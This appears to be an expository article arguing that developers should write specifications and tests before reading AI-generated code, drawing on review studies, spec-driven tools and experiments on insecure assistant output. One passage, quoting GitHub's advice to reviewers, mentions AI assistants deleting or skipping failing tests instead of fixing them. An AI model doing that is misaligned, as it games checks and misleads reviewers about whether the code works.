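# Writing specifications and tests before looking at AI-generated code

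## AI coding assistants, code review and the order of judgment

An AI coding assistant is a system that writes program code on request. Its output ranges from one suggested line to a change across many files, and the developer who receives it has to decide whether to keep it. Code review is the inspection of a proposed change. A reviewer can form an opinion as she reads the code, or she can first write down what correct code would do and then compare the code with her description. The question is whether the order affects how many mistakes the same reviewer finds in the same code.

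### From a request to an accepted change

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), a study of more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting platform GitHub, describes the ordinary path of a change. It begins with an issue, a written description of a task, which the team discusses until it agrees on what to build. One developer takes the issue and works on a branch, a separate line of the project where her edits do not affect anyone else's. She records the work in commits, each a group of related edits that the team can later undo. When she has finished, she opens a pull request to tell her colleagues that the change is ready for review. They inspect it, ask for modifications and eventually merge it into the main branch. From time to time the team packages the project as a release for users.

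Where a developer first sees generated code depends on the kind of assistant. Autocomplete tools, such as GitHub Copilot at its launch in 2022, propose snippets as she types, and she accepts or rejects each one. With what Demirer and colleagues call a sync agent, she describes a task, and the agent edits several files and runs code while she watches, inspects intermediate results and approves changes. An async agent works without her once she assigns it an issue. It finds the relevant code on a remote machine, edits it, runs the tests and returns a draft pull request, which is the first thing she can review. Some tools, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, can work as either kind of agent.

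Autocomplete gives developers almost no time to write down what they expect before a suggestion appears. With an asynchronous agent, a developer could do this while the agent works. A colleague who receives the pull request can read the issue before opening the code.

Such a colleague is not always available. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, report that in public GitHub projects the developer who invoked the agent was the only person to examine 40.1% of agent-written pull requests, compared with 21.5% for human-written ones. They also found that the share of merged agent pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 towards the rate for human-written ones, about 14%, by early 2026. They warn that the rate of independent review for agent code is above or below the rate for human code depending on whether the invoking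 developer counts as a reviewer. Human review became less common at a software company where He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The share of all pull requests there that got any human review fell from 89% to 68%. The company had set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer, so it may not be typical.

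### How much code assistants write

The share of code written by AI depends on where it is measured and what is counted. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* attributes more than 80% of the lines merged into the company's own code in May 2026 to its model Claude. At the company that He and colleagues studied, about 90% of pull requests carried an "AI-created" label by April 2026. Across more than 700 software companies, however, agents accounted for 10.8% of pull requests as of March 2026, according to a Harvard study by Fiona Chen and James Stratton reported in UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases*. That figure probably excludes much of the code that people had an assistant write but submitted themselves. According to a study in *Science* cited by Fortune (2026), AI wrote about 29% of Python functions from the United States on GitHub.

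Human review has become the bottleneck because the amount of code has grown faster than the number of reviewers. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold over early 2025 while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so the load per reviewer roughly doubled. The share of pull requests that received a written human comment fell from about 39% to about 21%. Demirer and colleagues estimate that developers who adopt all three kinds of AI coding tool make 180% more commits but only 30% more releases. They attribute the gap to the human stages between commit and release.

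There is disagreement about how to respond. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that human review of AI output is a dead end because the queue grows as code is written faster, and review becomes a formality. It proposes that an independent agent review the code instead, with people stepping in when the agent flags uncertainty or a change crosses a risk threshold. Murphy-Hill's *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) provides some evidence that this alone may not bring much relief. In a survey of 2,590 people at a large software company, those who used AI review did not report less difficulty keeping up with the volume, although this is a correlation, and teams with the longest queues may have been the keenest to try it. Developers rated shifting more of the burden of review to the people who request and submit the code as one of the most useful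 strategies. Writing down expectations before the code arrives is one way to do this, but it takes time that is already short, so it is worthwhile only if it finds enough mistakes.

### The basic terms, on one small function

Any check, whether a person or an agent carries it out, needs something to compare the code with. Suppose a developer at a bank wants a function that decides whether a customer may withdraw money. The bank's rule is that the amount must be greater than zero and no greater than the balance. She asks an assistant, which returns three lines of Python:

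```python
def can_withdraw(balance, amount):
    remaining = balance - amount
    return remaining >= 0
```

The bank's rule is a **specification**, a statement of what the code must do and must not do. This one is a sentence of prose; developers also write specifications as examples, as tests or in formal logic. A **test** is an executable check that runs the code on a chosen input and compares the result with an expected one. Here is a test for the function:

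```python
assert can_withdraw(100, -50) == False
```

The line calls the function with a balance of 100 and a request for minus 50, and the test passes only if the function returns False. The function subtracts minus 50 from 100 to get 150, which is not below zero, so it returns True and the test fails. The failure exposes a **defect**, a place where the code departs from what its users or developers intended. This defect is also a **vulnerability**, because an attacker can exploit it. If the rest of the program then subtracts the amount from the balance, a customer who "withdraws" minus 50 gains 50.

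The source of the expected answer, False, is called the **oracle**. Mughal and Bilal (2026) call it the difficult part of a test because, for most real programs, nobody knows the right answers in advance and working them out by hand takes a lot of effort. Their paper, *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, reviews 83 studies in which language models produce or act as oracles. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) notes that one engineer's oracle may also differ from another's. For example, a bank that allows overdrafts would want a different answer when a customer with 100 asks for 101, and reading the function would not settle which bank is right.

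Mughal and Bilal sort oracles by what a person would cite to defend the verdict. For the withdrawal test, that is the bank's rule, which does not depend on the code. A developer can also take the expected answer from the code itself, by running the function on 100 and minus 50, seeing True, and recording that as the expected result. Her test then passes despite the defect. It will detect later changes to the function, but it will also fail when somebody repairs the defect. The two tests differ by only one word. Mughal and Bilal present their ranking of oracles as a conceptual claim, without measured error rates, and they acknowledge that a faulty specification can be a worse guide than a well-tested program.

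### Three orders of work

The most direct way to review `can_withdraw` is to **read the code and judge it**. The developer sees a subtraction and a comparison, checks them against her general sense of the task and finds nothing odd. Both lines do what they appear to do, but a condition is missing. To notice that, she has to think of an input that nothing in the code brings to mind. She forms her idea of correct behaviour while looking at the assistant's answer, and she doesn't record it.

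She can also **read the code and then write tests**. GitHub recommends something close to this for reviewing AI-generated code. It tells reviewers to run the automated tests and scanning tools first and then check the change against the project's purpose, and it gives a sample prompt for asking an assistant which functional tests are missing. It also tells them to distrust code that "looks right" but does not match their intent, and to watch for tests that the assistant has deleted or skipped instead of fixing. Existing tests record expectations set before the change, but there may be none for new behaviour, and the reviewer then makes them up just after reading the code. Having just read a subtraction, she may well try withdrawals of 30, 100 and 101 from a balance of 100. The function returns True, True and False, which are all correct, so her tests miss the defect.

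The remaining order is to **write expectations, then read and run the code**. Before she opens the function, the developer reads through the bank's rule and writes down that 30 and 100 should be allowed and that 101, 0 and minus 50 should be refused. When she runs the code, the results for 0 and minus 50 differ from what she wrote. Because her answers are on record, she can't dismiss the difference and has to find out whether the error is in the function or in her expectations.

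Writing expectations down first does not guarantee a better result. A developer who never thinks of a negative amount will write down 30, 100 and 101 and miss the defect, whichever order she works in. But code she has not yet seen cannot influence her expectations. Writing first should therefore help if reviewers make mistakes because the first answer they see pulls their judgment towards it (anchoring), or because they check a machine's output less than it needs (automation bias). It will not prevent mistakes that come from not knowing what the bank wants.

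### Myers's rule

The advice to decide the expected result beforehand is much older than AI assistants. Glenford Myers's first testing principle in *The Art of Software Testing* (1979) is that a test case must define the expected output. According to the second edition, whose wording O'Reilly's *Software Testing Principles* reproduces, a test case consists of a description of the input and a precise description of the correct output for that input, and the tester should spell out the output in advance.

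Myers's reason was that a tester who has not defined the expected result is likely to accept a plausible but wrong result as correct, because of what he called "the eye seeing what it wants to see." He thought this happened even to people looking for errors, because they still subconsciously wanted the program to succeed. *Myers' testing principles* (2015), a set of University of Auckland lecture slides, quotes a related passage in which Myers reports experiments where many subjects missed errors whose symptoms were plainly visible in the program's printed output.

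Myers was writing about people who checked such listings by eye. In a modern test the computer compares the values accurately, but wishful seeing can still affect the developer's choice of expected value. The developer who ran `can_withdraw` first and copied True into her test made the mistake Myers described, and the automated test then preserved it.

Three more of his principles bear on the withdrawal example. He advised programmers to avoid testing their own programs, partly because someone who has misread the specification will probably repeat the misreading in the tests. He also advised testers to try invalid and unexpected inputs as well as valid ones. In his example, a program classifies triangles by the lengths of their sides, and few people test it with 1, 2 and 5, which cannot form a triangle. Finally, testers should check that the program does nothing it shouldn't. A payroll program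 that prints every paycheck correctly is still wrong if it also prints checks for employees who do not exist. The withdrawal of minus 50 is a similar case. A developer could define all her expected results in advance, as the first principle requires, and still miss it by listing only sensible withdrawals.

Myers's rule only requires developers to write down the expected result before running the test. A developer who reads `can_withdraw`, then writes down that minus 50 should give False, and then runs the test has followed the rule, although she read the code first. Writing expectations before reading the code is a stricter practice, and the case for it assumes that seeing a program's source code distorts a person's idea of the right answer in the way that seeing its output does. This is plausible, since generated code is itself a proposed answer and usually a tidy-looking one, but Myers's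 remarks about output listings are not evidence for it.

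## What counts as committing to an expectation first

### Three conditions

An expectation about a piece of code is a **prior commitment** if a person came up with it, she did so before seeing the code, and she recorded it so that any later change would be visible. The bank developer met all three conditions when she wrote down that the function should refuse 0 and -50 before opening `can_withdraw`.

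If the expectation doesn't come from a person, a developer may only be comparing the assistant's work with itself. Suppose she asks for a function that lets customers withdraw up to their balance. The assistant drafts a requirement that the system shall refuse any amount above the balance, then writes `can_withdraw` to match. The requirement and the code agree, but both leave out negative amounts. *Requirements analysis*, an article from the makers of Kiro, Amazon's AI programming environment, describes a similar outcome when requirements are vague. The code compiles and the tests pass, but the behaviour differs from what the developer intended because the model has filled the gaps in its own way.

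The person does not have to write the specification or test herself. If she tells the assistant that the function must refuse zero and negative amounts, and the assistant turns this into a test, the expectation is still hers. The expectation can also come from a colleague's issue or the bank's rulebook, as long as she works out what it implies for particular inputs before she opens the code.

A developer who has already seen the code may take her expectation from it without noticing. That expectation may be just as good as one formed beforehand, but neither she nor anyone else can tell how much of it came from the assistant. Reading the summary that an agent attaches to its pull request carries the same risk, since the summary reveals how the agent interpreted the task.

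An expectation that a developer keeps in her head can shift. If she finds that a withdrawal function accepts 0, she may decide that she never meant to rule it out. Psychologists call this hindsight bias. Committing a note of the expectation to the project's history before the agent starts is enough to prevent it, because the history keeps the old text. *Understanding Specification-Driven Code Generation with LLMs* (Rosa, Moreno-Lumbreras et al., 2026) describes a stricter record. The paper's editor extension, CURRANTE, logs each action with the time and a hash, a short fingerprint of the text that changes when the text does. The developer can still change her mind under either method, but the record will show that she did.

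These conditions apply to each expectation separately. If a ten-line specification contains three lines the developer decided on and seven the assistant added, only the developer's three count as prior commitments.

### Forms of commitment

Developers can write the same expectation in several forms. The table orders these forms by how many inputs they cover and how little room they leave to argue later that the code complies.

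| Form | For the withdrawal function | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Prose requirement | The amount must be greater than zero and no greater than the balance | Whether a refusal means returning False or stopping with an error |
| Worked examples | With a balance of 100, allow 30 and 100; refuse 101, 0 and minus 50 | Every other input |
| Executable tests | `assert can_withdraw(100, -50) == False`, and so on | Every other input, but not the form of the answer |
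| General property | For any balance and any amount of zero or less, the result is False | All positive amounts |
| Formal contract | For whole-number inputs, the result is True exactly when 0 < amount ≤ balance | Inputs that are not whole numbers |
| Second implementation | `return 0 < amount <= balance` | Nothing about the result, for any input on which both versions run |

The order is approximate, because the bank's prose rule covers a withdrawal of minus 50, while tests written by someone who thought only of positive amounts do not. The advantage of tests is that a computer checks the code against them, so nobody can interpret the rule generously after seeing the result.

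A general property covers inputs the developer has not thought of individually. In property-based testing, a tool generates hundreds or thousands of random inputs and looks for one that breaks the rule. If the tool finds one, it "shrinks" that input to the smallest one that still fails. For `can_withdraw` and the property in the table, this would probably be a balance of 0 and an amount of 0. Kiro's *Correctness with Property-based tests* warns that such testing proves nothing about inputs the tool did not try, and that a property can be too weak to catch wrong behaviour. For example, a function that always returned False would satisfy the property in the table, but no customer could withdraw money.

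A formal contract would rule that function out. It states a precondition that the inputs must satisfy and a postcondition that the result must then satisfy. A program can check the contract each time the function runs, or a proof tool can try to prove that the code satisfies it for every permitted input. Such a proof only shows that the code matches the contract, so a developer who wrote 0 ≤ amount by mistake would get a proof of the wrong rule.

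For a function this small, the second implementation is almost the same line as the contract. The two differ more when the right answer takes more than a line of logic to state, as with the tables of results from a clinical trial. Statisticians check these tables by **double programming**. One programmer writes a program that turns the patient data into a table, and a colleague writes another from the same specification without looking at the first. A comparison program then lists every value that differs between the two outputs, and the programmers trace each difference to a mistake in one of the programs or an ambiguity in the specification. If the outputs agree, a slip such as dropping a patient from the count is unlikely, because both programmers would have had to make it. An error in the specification can still get through, because both programmers followed it.

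A reviewer of AI-generated code could write her own version before opening the assistant's. This commits her to the most detailed expectation, but it usually takes the most work because she has to do by hand what she wanted to delegate. She might do it only for the riskiest calculation, or write a slow, simple version that nobody would put into production. Her version will also include choices she never meant to make, such as the order of the rows, so some differences between the two versions will not be defects. Having another AI model write the comparison version would save her time, but then the expectation would not come from a person.

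### Test-driven development and test-driven code review

In **test-driven development**, a programmer works in short cycles, writing a failing test, then the code that passes it, and then tidying the code. The AI Alliance, an industry group, traces the idea of treating specifications as code to this practice in the late 1990s. A developer who writes the failing test herself and leaves the code to an assistant commits to an expectation first in the first cycle. By the fifth cycle, she may have read four rounds of the assistant's code, which could influence her next tests.

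Tests written first can also differ in purpose. Steve Freeman, a practitioner of test-driven development, warned in a 2010 blog comment against confusing it with "proper testing", because he and others write tests to guide their designs. A test that helps a programmer decide how to call `can_withdraw` may do little to check how it handles negative amounts. A recorded sentence of prose is also enough to count as a prior commitment, even without a test.

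A project that uses an agent can follow the rules of test-driven development without anyone forming an expectation. For example, a sample set of project rules from the consultancy Xebia requires "tests written and approved before any implementation code", but does not specify who writes them. If the agent writes the tests and the developer only approves them, the tests come before the code but do not come from her.

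In **test-driven code review**, a reviewer reads the tests submitted with a finished change before reading the changed production code. Zembrod (2010), in *Test Driven Code Review*, recommended this to colleagues at Google and elsewhere because tests often answered his first questions about new code, which were what it was about and what it was supposed to do. He called tests that didn't answer these questions "poorly-specifying". They often relied heavily on mocks, which are stand-ins for other parts of a program.

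A reviewer who reads the tests first starts from a written expectation that belongs to the author of the change. Arjan Kranenburg objected in a comment on Zembrod's post that she may lose some objectivity, because she begins to think like the person who wrote the tests and, in most cases, the code. When an agent has written both, the tests may not reflect any human expectation. The benefit is uncertain even with human-written code. Spadini reported in *Test-Driven Code Review* (2019) that reviewers who read the tests first found the same proportion of defects in production code as other reviewers.

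### Spec-driven development tools

Spec-driven development looks closer to prior commitment. GitHub, which publishes a free toolkit for it called Spec Kit, sums it up as defining what to build before building it. The full process in GitHub's *Quick Start Guide* has nine commands, which the guide illustrates with Taskify, a small program for managing a team's work:

1. **Constitution.** The developer sets ground rules for the project, for example that the program must validate all user input.
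2. **Specify.** She describes what to build and why. The Taskify description is two sentences long and mentions five users, four columns of tasks and no login. The agent expands it into a specification.
3. **Clarify.** The agent asks about anything that is underspecified and adds her answers.
4. **Plan.** She names the technologies to use, and the agent writes the technical design.
5. **Checklist.** The agent generates a list of checks on whether the specification is complete, clear and consistent. The reviewer decides which items to tick.
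6. **Tasks.** The agent divides the work into ordered tasks.
7. **Analyze.** The agent reports conflicts and gaps between the documents without changing them.
8. **Implement.** The agent carries out the tasks. If any checklist items are still unticked, it asks before starting.
9. **Converge.** The agent compares the code with the documents and adds tasks for whatever is missing. The developer repeats the last two commands until it finds no more gaps.

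A shorter path for smaller features omits the constitution, the clarifying questions, the checklist and the analysis. GitHub's *Spec-driven development with AI* (2025), the post that introduced the toolkit, describes the division of labour: "The AI generates the artifacts; you ensure they're right."

Kiro divides the work similarly. In its *Requirements-First Workflow*, the developer enters a prompt and Kiro generates a file of requirements. Each requirement follows a pattern called EARS (Easy Approach to Requirements Syntax), which states how the system shall respond when something happens. For example, when a user submits an email address that already exists, the system shall display the error "Email already registered". The developer reviews the requirements, adds missing cases and confirms them. Kiro then generates a design, which she also reviews, and a list of tasks. It carries out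 the tasks one at a time or all together.

A developer's review can be as brief as typing "LGTM" (looks good to me) to move on from the design stage, according to Kiro's documentation. The documentation also notes that the task list often puts writing tests last unless she instructs the tool otherwise. Kiro's *Feature Specs* also describes a variant that starts from a technical design and derives the requirements from it. This is useful when speed or compliance limits what is feasible, but any misunderstanding in the proposed solution can pass into the requirements.

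In both tools, the developer's prompt, her answers and the cases she adds can count as prior commitment if she provides them before the code exists. The assistant drafts the rest, and she approves it. Spec-driven development does not have to work this way. Microsoft (2026) describes teams that define requirements, acceptance criteria and edge cases up front and then use AI to generate the code and tests from them. If team members write those criteria themselves, the criteria meet the condition that a person is the source.

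The clarifying questions may be more useful here than the approval stages. Kiro's *Quick Spec* mode asks the developer about scope, constraints and edge cases, then generates the requirements, design and tasks in one pass, with no approval in between. Kiro recommends the slower process where the quality of requirements is critical. Still, a developer can skim a page of plausible requirements before approving it, but has to consult the bank's rule to answer "What should happen if the amount is zero?" This advantage disappears if the tool suggests an answer along with the question.

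### Hard cases

*Approving a test that the assistant proposed.* In CURRANTE, the model drafts tests from a written specification before it writes the function. The user can delete a test, ask the model to explain it, or have the model generate another. Suppose the model proposes that a withdrawal of minus 50 should return False. The developer approves the test before she sees the code, and the log records her approval, but she had already seen the model's answer when she judged it. If seeing an answer first influences people's judgment, the proposed test can influence hers.

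Approving a test is still easier than approving code, because she can check one input and one result against the bank's rule without following program logic. The larger problem is that the model may omit a test, such as one for a negative amount, which leaves her nothing to reject. Approval is therefore weaker than prior commitment, and researchers study it as a separate condition. A tool could bring approval closer to prior commitment by showing her only the input and asking for the expected result, although the model would still choose the inputs.

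Rosa and colleagues have published the plan for an experiment with CURRANTE, but no results. All participants will use the same workflow, so the experiment can show how people edit proposed tests, but not whether they would do better or worse if they read the code first.

The tools encourage developers to revise the specification after seeing a draft. GitHub calls the specification a "living artifact", and Kiro's guidance is that changing requirements after the design stage is expected. Such revisions can be useful. For example, a draft of `can_withdraw` may make the developer realise that nobody has decided what to do about frozen accounts. Any requirement she adds at this point is not a prior commitment with respect to that draft, but the lines she leaves unchanged still count as prior commitments if she wrote them before seeing it.

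Changing a line so that the code now passes needs more care. When a property test fails, Kiro lets the developer change the code, the test or the requirement, and any of the three may be at fault. A reason from outside the code, such as the bank confirming that it allows overdrafts, justifies changing the requirement, but the code already allowing them does not. If the assistant then writes a new draft, the developer will have revised the line before seeing that draft but after seeing the old one, which the new code may closely resemble.

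A developer can commit to expectations about a change even if she already knows the code being changed. Suppose she has maintained `can_withdraw` for a year and asks the assistant to add an overdraft limit. If she writes down what the new limit should allow and refuse before she sees the change, those expectations count. Her expectations about the rest of the function's behavior may come from the old code, and so repeat its defect with negative amounts.

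Kiro's bug-fix format helps to keep these apart by listing current, expected and unchanged behaviour separately. Kiro's *New spec types* explains that Kiro fills in the sections itself and generates tests for all three, which check that the bug exists, that the fix removes it and that the rest still works as before. To commit to an expectation first, a developer would write the expected behaviour herself before seeing the fix. For the unchanged behaviour, she can copy results from the old program, although she will also copy any defects.

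### The argument in five premises

The case for writing expectations first depends on five premises:

1. Reviewers accept a lot of faulty code from AI assistants.
2. Seeing the code first is part of the cause.
3. Expectations that reviewers form beforehand are less likely to be wrong in the same places as the code.
4. Reviewers can state these expectations correctly and completely enough.
5. The gain is worth the time.

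Evidence that reviewers miss defects would support the first premise but not the second. Reviewers may miss defects because they are rushed or do not know the bank's rules, and writing expectations before reading the code would then help little. Even if developers who write expectations first find more defects, that may be because they spent longer thinking about the task. A fair test would compare them with developers who spend the same time writing expectations after reading the code.

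The third premise concerns **correlated errors**, which occur when two sources of answers are wrong on the same cases more often than they would be by chance. Suppose, as an invented example, that a yes-or-no function is wrong in 100 of 1,000 situations, and that the developer's expectations are also wrong in 100. If the errors are unrelated, they coincide in about 10 situations, and comparing the function's answers with her expectations exposes its other 90 wrong answers. If she took her expectations from the code, all 100 errors could coincide, and the comparison would expose none.

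The third premise could be false even if the second is true, because the developer and the assistant can misread a vaguely worded issue in the same way.

Gaps in her expectations matter even when her errors are unrelated to those in the code. If she states an expectation for only 600 of the 1,000 situations, and the faults are spread evenly, she misses 46 of the 100 faults, 40 because she stated no expectation and 6 because her expectation was also wrong.

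Besides writing the expectations, she has to spend time sorting out her own mistakes. If she covers all 1,000 situations and her errors are unrelated to the code's, the comparison produces about 180 disagreements. In 90 of them the code is right and she is wrong, but she has to investigate the disagreements to find out which ones.

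## How often developers accept insecure or wrong code from assistants

The premise that reviewers accept a lot of faulty code is easy to confuse with the claims that assistants write a lot of faulty code and that using them makes code worse overall. Suppose an assistant writes 100 functions for a developer, and 40 of them contain a defect. She repairs 24 of the 40 and keeps the other 16. The assistant's **fault rate** is 40%. Her **acceptance rate** for faulty code is 16 out of 40, which also happens to be 40%. The **net effect** of using the assistant depends on how many defective functions she would have written alone. If she would have written 20, the assistant reduced the number to 16, but if she would have written 10, it increased the number.

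A developer deciding whether to use an assistant needs to know its net effect. The case for writing expectations first depends instead on the 16 defects that got through review, because a better review could still find them, regardless of how many she would have made alone. The best-known studies measured a fault rate or a net effect, but people often cite them as if they had measured acceptance.

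### How much generated code is faulty

The most cited fault rate comes from Pearce and colleagues, who tested GitHub Copilot on 89 scenarios built around the most dangerous entries in a public catalogue of software weaknesses. *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (2026) reports that about 40% of the 1,689 programs Copilot generated were vulnerable. A 2023 replication found that the share of insecure suggestions had fallen from 36.54% to 27.25%, as Klemmer, Horstmann and colleagues (2024) report in *Using AI Assistants in Software Development*.

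These scenarios invite security mistakes, so they do not measure the fault rate of everyday code. An automatic scanner found certain weaknesses in only about 2% of Copilot's answers to HumanEval, a set of exercises that test whether code works (cited in *Lost at C*, Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues, 2022). The two figures differ by a factor of 20 mainly because the tasks differ, although the detection method may also contribute.

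Fu and colleagues studied Copilot code that developers had already put into public GitHub projects. *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* reports that they found weaknesses in 29.5% of the Python snippets and 24.2% of the JavaScript snippets. Because developers had kept all of these snippets, the figures depend on both how often Copilot suggested faulty code and how often developers accepted it. Nobody recorded the rejected suggestions, which would be needed to separate the two rates.

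Code can also be wrong without being insecure. In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023) gave 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, to the free version of ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. They found incorrect information in 52% of the answers, counting mistakes in the explanations. Only 28% of the incorrect answers, or about 15% of all answers, had errors in the code itself. Of the code errors, 48% were wrong logic, 39% were wrong uses of a library or function, and 2% were syntax errors. A syntax error usually stops the program, so the developer learns about it at once, but code with wrong logic can run without an error message, as `can_withdraw` does.

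The fault rate also depends on the code already in the project. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) warns that new code can be much less secure when the existing code is insecure, because an agent that reads the project may copy its patterns. In the experiment, agents get the same task in repositories with secure neighbouring code, insecure neighbouring code or no neighbouring code. A developer working on an old, carelessly written program may therefore get worse code than the published rates suggest.

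### An experiment with five security tasks

To find an assistant's net effect, researchers have to compare people who have one with people who do not. Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2023), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, recruited 54 people and analysed the work of the 47 who passed a short programming check and stayed to the end. Of these, 66% were undergraduates, 19% were graduate students and 15% were professionals. They were randomly assigned, 33 to work with an assistant and 14 without one.

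The assistant ran on OpenAI's codex-davinci-002. Participants typed requests into a separate window and copied whatever they wanted into their own code. Both groups could search the web, and both knew the problems related to security. They had up to two hours for six tasks. The researchers later dropped one task because its wording was too vague.

| Task | Secure answers with the assistant | Secure answers without it | Typical mistake with the assistant |
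|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt text (Python) | 21% | 43% | A trivial cipher, such as swapping letters |
| Sign a message (Python) | 3% | 21% | An unsafe source of random numbers |
| Open files only from one folder (Python) | 12% | 29% | Following links that lead out of the folder |
| Add a name and an age to a database (JavaScript) | 36% | 50% | Pasting the user's text into a database command |
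| Turn a number into text with commas (C) | 21% | 14% | Overflow with very large numbers |

The assisted group did worse on four of the five tasks. The mistake in the database task allows SQL injection, in which someone types a command into the name field and the database runs it. In the C task, the assisted group had the higher share of secure answers, but none of those answers fully did what the task asked. Some printed the number instead of returning it, which is easier and gives a programmer fewer chances to make a security mistake.

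The control group had only 14 people, so each accounts for 7 percentage points. In the signing task, one of the 33 assisted participants gave a secure answer, compared with three of the 14 in the control group. The paper's figures for the database task are inconsistent. Its text reports that 36% of assisted participants and 7% of the control group wrote code open to SQL injection, and describes this difference as significant. Its results table gives 21% for the control group, which would make the gap about half as large.

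Perry and colleagues also combined the five tasks in a regression, a statistical model that adjusted for each person's security training, student status and years of programming. Participants with access to the assistant had about half the odds of giving a secure answer, but the p-value was 0.056, just above the usual threshold of 0.05, so chance remains a possible explanation. When they ran the regression on each task separately, they found no significant effect of the assistant after correcting for multiple tests. The claim in the abstract that assisted participants wrote "significantly less secure code" is stronger than this analysis supports.

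The results on confidence were more consistent. On all five tasks, participants with the assistant were on average more confident than the control group that their answers were secure. Among people who wrote insecure encryption code, those with the assistant rated the code's security at 3.5 on average, and those without it at 2.0. Participants with insecure answers also trusted the assistant more. In the folder task, they rated their trust at 4.0, while those with secure answers rated it at 1.5, although only four people had secure answers.

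A developer who wrongly believes her code is secure has little reason to keep checking it. One participant received insecure signing code that lacked an import statement. The participant added the import, tested whether the signing worked, and submitted the code when the tests passed. In the C task, another participant's tests missed an overflow and a buffer that was one character too short. Both participants tested the code after seeing it, and checked whether it worked but not whether it was safe. These two cases do not show that they would have thought of better tests beforehand.

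### The shopping-list experiment

Sandoval and colleagues found no clear sign of harm from using an AI assistant. They asked computer science students to complete 11 functions of a shopping-list program, for adding, removing, swapping and saving items. The program was in C, a language in which programmers manage memory directly and can easily make dangerous mistakes. Of 105 students who signed up, 58 submitted code that the researchers could analyse, and half of those 58 had been randomly assigned an assistant. The students had two weeks and a set of basic tests. The assistant used OpenAI's code-cushman-001 and showed short suggestions in grey at the cursor, much as Copilot did.

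Three of the researchers then read the submissions together, without knowing which group each came from, and marked every security weakness they saw. They reported that assisted students produced critical security bugs at a rate at most 10% higher than the control group. The 10% is an upper bound, but Klemmer and colleagues describe the finding as an increase of "only 10%".

The researchers chose 10% as the largest increase in severe weaknesses per line of code that they would tolerate. They borrowed the method from medical trials, where a new drug may be acceptable if its side effects are at most slightly worse than the old one's. The assisted group had fewer severe weaknesses per line, by up to 22% among functions that passed the basic tests. The statistical test ruled out an increase of more than 10% for functions that compiled, meaning that the computer could translate them into a runnable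 program (p = 0.04). It narrowly failed to rule out such an increase for functions that passed the basic tests (p = 0.06).

The choice of measure also affects the result. Assisted students wrote longer programs, averaging 281 lines compared with 248, which lowers their number of weaknesses per line. Their number of severe weaknesses per compiling function was slightly higher than the control group's, at 2.21 compared with 2.09. The experiment appears to have found no clear difference between the groups.

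Both the assisted students and those who wrote everything themselves left about two severe weaknesses in each function that compiled. The similarity between the groups doesn't show that the assisted students reviewed the suggestions well, since many weaknesses remained in their code.

### Why the two experiments may differ

*Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) calls the conclusions of these two experiments partly conflicting. The conflict is smaller if an assistant's net effect depends on how well people do without it. In the shopping-list experiment, unassisted students made so many memory mistakes that an assistant prone to the same mistakes had little room to make the code worse. In Perry and colleagues' experiment, the Python tasks often depended on choosing a safe library or knowing a particular rule. Participants without an assistant had to look these up and might see a warning in the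 documentation. Perry and colleagues suggest that people with the assistant may have searched less. They also note that the mixed results came from their C task, the one most similar to the shopping list.

The experiments also differed in the form of assistance. A student who accepts a line or two at a time still has to work out most of the function, whereas a person who copies a complete answer may never think about what it leaves out. The shopping-list students also had two weeks instead of two hours. The model is a less likely explanation, because the group with the stronger model did worse. Since the experiments differ in all these ways at once, they cannot show which difference matters.

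*Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026) reports a more recent experiment in which 44 professional developers solved security tasks both with and without Copilot. With Copilot, they more often produced working code, especially on the harder tasks. But no participant wrote a fully secure solution in either condition, so that measure could not show whether Copilot made security worse. The developers knew that the researchers would evaluate security, yet only a few explicitly considered it while using Copilot, and many did not realise that their final code was insecure.

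### How often people miss a fault in front of them

Kabir and colleagues came closest to measuring acceptance directly. They chose eight of their Stack Overflow questions, five of which ChatGPT had answered incorrectly, and recruited 11 students and one software engineer. For each question, participants saw ChatGPT's answer and a human one, in random order and the same format, and rated how correct each was. They could run the code and search the web, but they could not look at Stack Overflow or ask ChatGPT. Each had 20 minutes and got through about five questions.

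The participants failed to recognise incorrect answers 39.34% of the time, but the study produced only 56 pairs of ratings, so the true rate could be much higher or lower. It is also unclear whether ordinary reviewers would do better or worse. The participants knew that their job was to look for errors, and they could compare each answer with a second one, which reviewers of generated code normally cannot do. However, they had about four minutes per question and no stake in the outcome. Some of the errors they missed were in the explanation and would never have reached a program.

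Every participant ran code from at least one answer, so a general refusal to test does not explain the missed errors. When the researchers asked about these errors afterwards, seven of the 12 said ChatGPT's logical explanations and thorough, readable solutions had convinced them. Six blamed their own lack of expertise, but the researchers found no significant relationship between familiarity with a topic and how often people missed errors in it. The first explanation is consistent with anchoring but does not demonstrate it, because a polished answer may also persuade someone who has already formed an opinion.

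In the same study, participants preferred ChatGPT's answer to the human one about 35% of the time, and 77% of the ChatGPT answers they preferred were incorrect. The 77% is less bad than it sounds because ChatGPT had answered five of the eight questions incorrectly, so picking its answers at random would have meant choosing an incorrect one about 63% of the time.

The shopping-list experiment also provides some evidence about acceptance, because Sandoval and colleagues traced one common bug through the logs. The program should store its own copy of each item's name, but the faulty version stores only the original name's location in memory. If another part of the program later releases that memory, the list points to something that no longer exists.

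The paper lists 24 assisted students who had this bug in their final programs. They saw 230 suggestions that contained it and accepted 53, or 23%. Twenty of the 24 accepted at least one. These figures leave out any students who avoided the bug, which makes acceptance look more common than it was. They also count repeated suggestions, since the assistant offered a new one whenever a student paused while typing. One student saw the bug 69 times and accepted it five times. Students may also ignore a grey suggestion without judging it to be wrong, so the 23% cannot be compared directly with the 39% for ChatGPT's answers.

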